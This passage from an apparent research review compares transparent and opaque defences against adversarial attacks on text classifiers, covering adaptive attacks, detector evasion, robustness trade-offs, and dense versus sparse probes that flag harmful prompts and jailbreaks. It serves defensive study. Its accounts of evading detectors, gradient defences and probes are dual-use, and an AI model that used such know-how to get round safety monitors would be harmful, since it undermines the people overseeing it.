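A readable rule can speed up the response to an attack because developers can see which part of the rule to reconsider. Under the naive Bayes formula, for instance, a flood of new words in spam dilutes the probability of every older spam word. When Graham-Cumming tested this on a filter that trained itself on its own verdicts, 341,700 extra one-word messages allowed 101 of 3,417 real spam messages through. He identified two simple fixes: delete rarely seen words from the database, or stop the filter from training on everything. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) describes an attack on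 another visible feature, POPFile's counting of every repetition of a word. Filters such as SpamBayes counted only the messages that contained the word.

Some weaknesses have no quick fix. Changing a threshold won't make FGWS restore the original word if the attacker's substitute is equally common. The third claim is therefore stronger when the weakness lies in the principle of the defence than when the defender can fix it by changing a setting or a word list.

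### Why the attack has to fit the defence

If attackers can learn how a defence works, the defence should be scored against adaptive attacks. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack must be designed after the defence is completely specified. If the developer then changes the defence, the attack must account for the new version.

Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of "very limited utility". Existing attacks were designed for earlier defences and may fail against a new one for superficial reasons. For example, some defences distort the gradients that an attack follows, so the attack stalls and the defence scores well, even though the model may have as many adversarial examples as before. An attacker who understands this can use the model's labels instead of its gradients.

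Even developers who test their defences with adaptive attacks often miss the attacks that work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, so the failure rate for text defences may differ.

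A standard attack such as TextFooler stops as soon as it fools the classifier and doesn't try to evade a detector. If a detector catches 95% of the resulting texts, that figure applies only to attackers who aren't trying to evade it.

The way experimenters combine several attacks can also inflate a score. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the defended system labels text x correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. Reporting the result of the most successful attack gives

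min over a of [ average over x of c(a, x) ]

But a real attacker can try every attack on each text and keep whichever works, which gives

average over x of [ min over a of c(a, x) ]

Suppose three attacks each fool the system on 20% of texts, with no overlap. Accuracy is 80% when each attack is scored separately, but 40% when a text counts as correct only if the system withstands all three. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends choosing the most effective attack for each input, which gives the 40% figure.

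### Which transparent defences faced an informed attacker

The table compares the main tests of several defences that are at least partly transparent. "Stored attacks" are texts prepared in advance to fool the undefended classifier.

| Defence | Attacks in the tests | Outside the tests |
|---|---|---|
| RobEn | Every permitted typo | Synonyms and other kinds of typo |
| RanMASK | Any change to a limited number of words, covered by a proof | Changes to more words |
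| Prototype networks | Standard attacks run directly on the defended classifier, and stored attacks | Attacks designed around the prototypes |
| FGWS | Stored attacks, and a preliminary test with common substitutes | A thorough search for common substitutes |
| WDR, GPS and RTD-Guard | Stored attacks | Attacks that also try to avoid the detector |
| EDIT | Stored attacks, and adaptive ones that never query its detector | Attacks that use the detector's answers |

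Publishing how RobEn or RanMASK works does not weaken their guarantees, which already assume an attacker who knows everything except RanMASK's random draws. The tests of prototype networks provide weaker evidence, but the attacks in them at least used the target system's outputs.

Scores on stored attacks, such as those for WDR, GPS and RTD-Guard, don't show how well a detector will work once attackers know about it. These defences may still work, and the missing evidence is no reason to prefer an opaque detector with the same kind of score, since attackers can query that too.

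To measure how much seeing the rule helps an attacker, an experimenter would test one defence against two attackers with the same number of queries, only one of whom had read the rule. The experimenter would then compare the defence's accuracy under each attack. None of the tests in the table makes this comparison, so they can't show how much security a defender would gain by hiding the rule.

Tests should also cover the explanations and alarms that an operator receives. *AdvChar* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers can manipulate explanations of text classifiers, and Rusert shows that attackers can make attack detectors unreliable. Highlighted words and alarms may therefore be unreliable during an attack, even if they were accurate on ordinary text.

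### Does repair disrupt the attacker's search?

Sabir and colleagues plausibly suggest that repairing a text also disrupts the attacker's search. An attacker who replaces "excellent" with "first-class" normally learns how much the classifier's confidence has changed. If EDIT restores the original word before classification, the confidence barely changes, and the attacker may wrongly conclude that the word doesn't matter.

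Pruthi and colleagues' spelling corrector offers some indirect support, because its "a" fallback hid the differences between misspellings from the attacker. But EDIT chooses its replacements differently, and its repairs sometimes fail. An attacker could treat EDIT and the classifier as one system and look for changes that survive the repair.

Sabir and colleagues list their reliance on stored examples as a limitation and leave real-time tests against attacks that use the model's scores to future work. Until someone runs such a test, the disruption is a hypothesis. A direct test would run the same attack on the classifier with and without EDIT and compare the attack's success rate and number of queries.

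### Opening a defence to auditors

A defender can give auditors, such as a regulator or an outside testing company, access to a system's code, weights, thresholds, word lists and logs without making them all public. The auditors could design adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the system, check whether the highlighted words affect its decisions, and look for dialect words that it mishandles. This would keep much of transparency's value for finding faults, while outsiders would still have to query the system to learn the weights.

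The platform's moderators could still see the evidence they need to judge alarms, and could explain a removal to the post's author without revealing the detector's word scores. But the author couldn't check the detector independently.

Restricting access would also exclude people who might notice something the auditors missed. Publishing the general method would let some of them examine it, and would probably give attackers little help if the defence has already withstood adaptive attacks. The defender could keep current thresholds and word counts private, as users of Graham's method did, and change them if they leak. Auditors should still assume in their tests that attackers have this information, because they can learn it through queries even if nobody leaks it.

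## Whether transparency costs accuracy or robustness

A defender who has no need to keep a defence secret may still choose an opaque one because it seems to work better. RobEn, which gives a word and its typos the same code from a printed table, appears to support this choice, since it lowered BERT's average accuracy on ordinary text by ten points. But that loss came from merging words, and an unreadable system that merged the same words would have lost as much. Claims about the price of transparency often combine three separate trade-offs:

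- Robustness against clean accuracy: does resisting attacks make a classifier worse on ordinary text?
- Transparency against clean accuracy: is a readable classifier worse on ordinary text?
- Transparency against robustness: is a readable defence easier to get past?

### Robustness against clean accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) construct an artificial task in which the conflict is unavoidable. One strong clue agrees with the correct label with probability p. Many weak clues reveal almost nothing separately, but together they give the label more than 99% of the time. The attacker can shift all the weak clues until they point to the wrong label, but can't reverse the strong one. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has an accuracy under attack of at most

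[p / (1 − p)] · δ

If the strong clue is right 95% of the time (p = 95%), a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary cases is right on at most 19% of attacked ones. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right on 95% of cases, whether ordinary or attacked.

Text attacks differ from this task in two ways. An attacker who swaps 6% of the words in a film review can't reverse every weak clue at once. And if the swaps preserve the meaning, the correct label stays the same, so a classifier that always agreed with human readers would be accurate on both versions. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) make a similar argument about images in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They found that images from different classes are further apart than the usual attacks can move them, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. The trade-off seen in practice would then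 come from the training methods.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. With N test texts, of which the model labels C correctly before the attack and S afterwards,

1 − S/N = (1 − C/N) + (C − S)/N

The first part is the ordinary error and the second is the share of texts that the attack flips. For TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, 86.4% = 9.1% + 77.3%, so almost all the error comes from flipped labels. Their training method, TRADES, minimises

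L(F(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(F(x′), F(x))

where β sets how heavily training penalises changes in the output. On a standard set of small pictures, raising β from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under attack from 49.1% to 56.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9%.

Results for text are less consistent. In *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), adversarial training on embeddings raised BERT's average score on a set of language tasks from 78.3 to 79.4. Gupta and colleagues trained on attacked texts instead, and accuracy on SST-2 fell by four points. Among the defences that change the input, the loss seems to depend on how much information they remove. ATINTER rewrites a few words and lost half a point or less, while RanMASK lost 12 points on star ratings when it hid about 90% of the words. Both use networks that nobody can interpret, so RanMASK lost accuracy despite being opaque.

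### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate. She says complex classifiers often do no better than simple ones on well-prepared data with meaningful features. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS may use more than 130 factors, but a rule with three conditions was about as accurate on data from Florida. The rule predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

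Rudin argues more generally that if a large and varied set of classifiers comes within a small margin of the best accuracy, the set probably contains a readable one. That is a reason to look for a readable classifier, though it doesn't guarantee that one exists or that anyone can find it. Rudin also objects to explaining an opaque model afterwards. An explanation that matched the model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere.

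Text is a difficult case for Rudin because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. The traditional readable text classifier ignores most of this context and adds up one weight for each word or short phrase. Wang and Manning (2012) tested such a classifier on IMDB in *Baselines and Bigrams*. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) tested others on Yelp and AG News in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, and Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) tested one on SST-2 in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. The table compares their results with BERT results from Jin and colleagues and, for SST-2, from Gupta and colleagues.

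| Dataset | Weighted words and phrases | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 91.2% | 90.9% |
| Yelp | 95.6% | 97.0% |
| AG News | 92.4% | 94.2% |
| SST-2 | 83.1% | 92.4% |

On long film reviews, the readable classifier matches BERT, although stronger transformers do better (RoBERTa scored 93.5% in Huang and colleagues' tests). It falls nine points behind BERT on the short extracts of SST-2, where the label can depend on how two or three words combine. The accuracy lost to readability on clean text therefore depends on the task. Even these classifiers are only partly readable, since those for Yelp and AG News can have 500,000 weights, and a person can look up the weight of "excellent" but can't read the whole list. None of the three experiments attacked the readable classifiers, so they provide no evidence about robustness.

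A large opaque model is not always more accurate than a transparent one. Sourati and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to label the texts they had used to test prototype networks, which classify a text by its distance from learned reference points. GPT-4o scored 71.4% on AG News, where every prototype network scored at least 92.9%, but it led on IMDB with 99.4%. The comparison mainly shows the value of training on the task, because the prototype networks had that training and GPT-4o received only an instruction and the text.

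Rudin's critics question how much readability matters, as well as how much accuracy it sacrifices. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors reasonably use treatments whose mechanism nobody understands if trials show they work. By the same reasoning, a well-tested opaque filter would be better than a readable one that makes more mistakes. The analogy is weaker for text defences because attackers, unlike diseases, deliberately look for texts that differ from those in the test.

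In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw a small, clear model could predict its output better than people who saw no details, but they were worse at correcting its large mistakes. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) criticise prototype networks for images, a design that Rudin helped to develop. They found that two image regions can be close together for the network without looking alike to a person, so a readable design can still mislead the people who read it.

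### What a fair test needs

To measure the price of readability, an experimenter has to compare two versions of a system that differ in readability and in nothing else. Five conditions would make the comparison fair:

- Both versions learn from the same texts and start from the same pre-trained network.
- The developer tries equally many settings for each.
- The experimenter runs the same attack afresh against each version, with the same limits on queries and changed words.
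- The results include both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.
- People can actually use the readable version to predict or check decisions.

Two studies can name the same attack but run different versions of it. BERT-Attack considers up to 48 replacements for each piece of a word, so a word that BERT splits into four pieces can have more than five million combinations. Tuck and Verma avoided this search by using a version that swaps whole words. A defence that does well against one version might do worse against the other.

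The tests of prototype networks nearly meet these conditions, since each network had an ordinary counterpart and the attacks targeted both. But Sourati and colleagues tried many settings only for the prototype versions. With the best settings, attackers had to change a larger share of the words to fool the prototype version than the ordinary one in 71% of comparisons. When the results were averaged over all settings, this held in only 31%.

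The prototype versions were also larger. Each prototype has 393,216 numbers, so 64 prototypes add about 23% to the parameters of a standard BERT, by the published count. The gain could therefore come partly from the extra capacity, although using more than a small number of prototypes changed robustness little.

A better controlled comparison changes only one setting within the prototype networks. Raising λ_i, the weight that keeps prototypes close to readable texts, had little effect on robustness. This is some of the most direct evidence that a more readable classifier need not be easier to fool, but Sourati and colleagues did not test whether raising λ_i made the prototypes easier for people to understand.

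The control in I-Guard's tests, for which Mamta and Cocarascu retrained random weights, can't settle the question, because the finished models are equally opaque.

### Simpler detectors on the same features

Detectors allow a cleaner comparison, because an experimenter can keep the same measurements and change only the model that uses them to classify the text. In the 2023 IT-DT study, Sabir and colleagues trained five kinds of detector on the same statistics about word importance and word frequency. The table gives the average MCC for each, with the two kinds of boosted trees in one row. The last column converts MCC to accuracy using the formula accuracy = (1 + MCC) / 2, which assumes equal numbers of clean and attacked texts and equal error rates on both.

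| Detector | Average MCC | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (one weight per statistic) | 0.78 | 89% |
| Decision tree | 0.79 | 89% |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 93% |
| Boosted trees | 0.87 | 94% |

Choosing logistic regression over boosted trees lowers accuracy by about four or five points. On IMDB, logistic regression came close to the boosted trees, though the single decision tree did not. On AG News, the gap was large. Perhaps the normal range of the statistics differs between the four news topics, which a single weighted sum can't take into account.

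Using identical features makes the test only partly fair, because boosted trees can learn useful combinations of features, whereas logistic regression can use only those a developer supplies. Rudin's claim is about readable models whose developers have worked on the features, which nobody did here. Logistic regression on dozens of statistics is also not very readable, since few operators would know what a weight of 0.4 on the kurtosis of an attention map means.

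A detector with one feature and one threshold would be much easier to understand. The published values of Cohen's d for one such feature, the variance of EDIT's gradient map, allow a rough estimate of its accuracy. If the feature is normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, a threshold midway between their means would classify a share Φ(d/2) of the texts correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this estimate, averaged over BERT and RoBERTa, with the measured balanced accuracy of the complete detector.

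| Dataset | One threshold (estimate) | EDIT's boosted trees (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 84% | 87% |
| IMDB | 92% | 89% |
| SST-2 | 78% | 89% |
| Yelp | 97% | 94% |

The estimates are probably too high, because real measurements rarely follow such neat curves and the two columns may not cover the same mixture of attacks. Still, they suggest a single threshold could do nearly as well as the boosted trees on long reviews but much worse on short extracts. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, GradMask's single threshold also did almost as well as WDR's boosted trees.

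### Sparse and dense probes

Research on harmful prompts offers another close comparison. A language model represents each token by thousands of numbers, called activations, and a dense probe computes a weighted sum of all of them:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, and b a constant. The probe is simple, but nobody can tell why it produces a given output, because individual activations usually have no clear meaning.

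A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to make the activations readable. It approximates h as a sum of directions,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

where m may be many thousands but only a few of the values f are above zero for any one token. Researchers name each direction after looking at the texts that activate it most, for example "questions about explosives". A sparse probe then uses only a handful of these named features, so an operator can see which ones raised the alarm.

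Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared dense and sparse probes in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). Dense probes recognised harmful prompts almost perfectly, even when the test included jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals) unlike the training prompts. A sparse probe with one named feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, sparse probes did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse than dense ones on unfamiliar kinds. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half of that gap.

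The team also trained a dense probe on the autoencoder's approximation of h instead of h itself, and this probe did worse on unfamiliar prompts too. Part of the loss therefore comes from translating the activations into features, which discards some information about harmful intent. The experiment meets most of the conditions for a fair test, because both probes used the same model, the same prompts and a linear last step. Making the probe readable reduced its accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, at least with the autoencoders of the time. But the jailbreaks targeted the language model's refusals, not the probes, so the test doesn't show how well either probe would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

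Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern more broadly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They tested both kinds of probe on 113 classification datasets, with some tests using few examples, uneven classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. Sparse probes sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Anthropic had reported more favourable results in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), using features collected from every token of a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar benefits without an autoencoder when they applied simple methods to every token too.

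In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept these negative results and argue that named features are more useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. A defender could follow this advice by blocking prompts with a dense probe and using the named features to find out what new attacks have in common. This would give developers a readable tool for investigating attacks, but the decision to block a particular prompt would remain opaque.

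### Several defences under one protocol

Most developers compare their own defence with a few older ones, using attacks and limits they chose themselves. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to correct this in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, which compares many defences against word substitution under the same attack settings. Their own method, FreeLB++, had the highest accuracy on both clean and attacked texts from AG News and IMDB, which is further evidence that robustness and clean accuracy need not conflict in text. FreeLB++ is a form of adversarial training on embeddings and therefore opaque, but the benchmark mainly compared training methods and random voting, so the result doesn't show that readable rules such as FGWS would have done worse.

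In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark for detectors using texts altered by four attacks. Their opaque method, RDE, flags texts whose embeddings lie in a region with few others. It separated attacked texts from clean ones better than its competitors, including FGWS, in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model.

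Sabir and colleagues later compared RDE with four other detectors on altered texts from the same benchmark. The table shows their results, averaged over four datasets and two target models. The MLMD detector uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps in a text.

| Detector | What a person can read | Balanced accuracy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDIT | Summary statistics | 89.7% | 13.0% |
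| WDR | Effect of removing each word | 87.0% | 15.3% |
| Shapley signatures | Contribution of each word | 71.9% | 26.3% |
| RDE | A density score | 71.2% | 9.0% |
| MLMD | Changes after masking | 64.9% | 12.7% |

The detectors don't rank in order of how readable their evidence is. WDR comes second and its evidence is the easiest to check, while Shapley signatures also give a score for every word but do much worse. Some of the results reflect the test more than the method. On SST-2, RDE caught at most 0.2% of attacks while flagging 5% to 8% of clean texts. A detector that flagged texts at random at the same rate would have caught 5% to 8% of the attacks, so either the set-up was faulty or RDE scored the attacked texts as more normal than the clean ones. Without SST-2, its average balanced accuracy rises to 79.3%. RDE also used only clean texts for training, whereas EDIT, WDR and the Shapley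 detector used attacked examples too.

The detector based on Shapley signatures shows how much results can change between laboratories. Its developers, Huber and colleagues, reported an F1 of up to 0.94 on Yelp with a recurrent network as the target. With transformers and a wider range of attacks, it scored 0.68 and 0.65. Because the same defence can vary by more than 25 points, a difference of a few points between a readable and an opaque defence means little.

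### What IT-DT costs on ordinary text

A readable log doesn't reduce the harm from a mistaken repair. In the 2023 study, the median detector passed 88.5% of clean texts and therefore flagged 11.5%. Of those wrongly flagged, a median of 54.75% ended with the wrong label. The rough product is

0.115 × 0.5475 ≈ 0.063

or about 6% of ordinary texts.

This is an approximation, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three datasets had false alarm rates of 5%, 10% and 30%, and the shares of those false alarms that ended with a wrong label were 60%, 50% and 10%. The product of the medians is 5%, but the actual losses in accuracy are 3%, 5% and 3%, with a median of 3%.

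The 6% also probably overstates the loss of clean accuracy, which is the share of texts whose labels change from right to wrong minus the share whose labels change from wrong to right. Some of the texts in the 6% may already have had the wrong label before the repair, and other repairs may have corrected wrong labels by accident.

In 2023, Sabir and colleagues called the low repair score on clean texts desirable because it showed that the system had avoided unnecessary label changes. That would make sense if the score, 45.25%, counted changed labels, but their formula counts correct ones. Even if the score did count changed labels, repairs would have given a wrong label to at most 0.115 × 0.4525, or 5.2%, of ordinary texts, so the estimate hardly changes.

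The 2025 version, EDIT, did better. It wrongly flagged an average of 13% of clean texts, and about 31% of those ended with a wrong label, so about 4% of all clean texts were both wrongly flagged and mislabelled. This estimate excludes any errors introduced by EDIT's final spelling correction, which also applies to texts it never flagged.

Even 4% is a high price when attacks are rare. Suppose EDIT gives the right label to 84% of attacked texts, all of which would otherwise have fooled the classifier, and spoils the labels of 4% of clean ones. If a is the share of texts that are attacks, EDIT corrects more labels than it spoils only when

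0.84a > 0.04(1 − a)

which requires a to be above about 4.5%. With one attack per thousand texts, EDIT would correct 840 labels in a million and spoil about 40,000. An operator might still accept this if a successful attack did far more harm than an ordinary mistake. Otherwise, it would be better to use the detector's alarms without automatic repairs, or to raise its threshold.

### Results for the main defences

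The table gives one representative result for each of several defences. "Survival" is the share of texts classified correctly before the attack that are still classified correctly after it. The tests used different datasets and attacks, so the sizes of the gains cannot be compared across rows.

| Defence and test | What a person can read | Change in clean accuracy | Result under attack, without → with the defence | Adaptive attack? |
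|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (SST-2, TextFooler) | Nothing | −4.0 points | Survival 4.8% → 5.7% | No |
| ATINTER (AG News, TextFooler) | The rewritten text | −0.2 | Survival 18.2% → 73.0% | No |
| FGWS (IMDB, PWWS) | The rule and the replaced words | −0.2 | Accuracy 41.0% → 75.4% | Preliminary test only |
| RobEn (six tasks, typos) | The table of codes | −10.1 | Accuracy 6.6% → 71.3% | Yes, every permitted typo |
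| SEM (IMDB, PWWS) | The table of codes | −2.8 | Accuracy 40.7% → 89.3% | Not with a different thesaurus |
| RanMASK (IMDB for clean text, AG News for attacks) | The vote and the masked copies | −6.6 | More than half of labels certified against any five changed words | Covered by the proof |
| RTD-Guard (three datasets, four attacks) | The masked words and the change in confidence | Not applicable (flags 10% of clean texts) | Catches 98.4% of attacks | No |
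| EDIT (four datasets, seven attacks) | The log of words and replacements | Roughly −4 | Right label for 88.6% of flagged attacks | Partly, without access to the detector |
| Prototype networks (IMDB, five attacks) | The nearest stored examples | −0.2 | Attack success 82.4% → 67.6% with average settings | No |
| Rationale model (FEVER, added sentences) | The selected sentences | −2.9 | Accuracy 77.9% → 82.6% | No |
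| I-Guard (Hinglish, digits for letters) | The list of retrained blocks | +0.5 | Accuracy 40.3% → 67.1% | No |
| ExplainableGuard (SST-2, ensemble attack) | The prompt, the changes and the stated reasons | Not measured | Attack success 56.0% → 40.9% | No |
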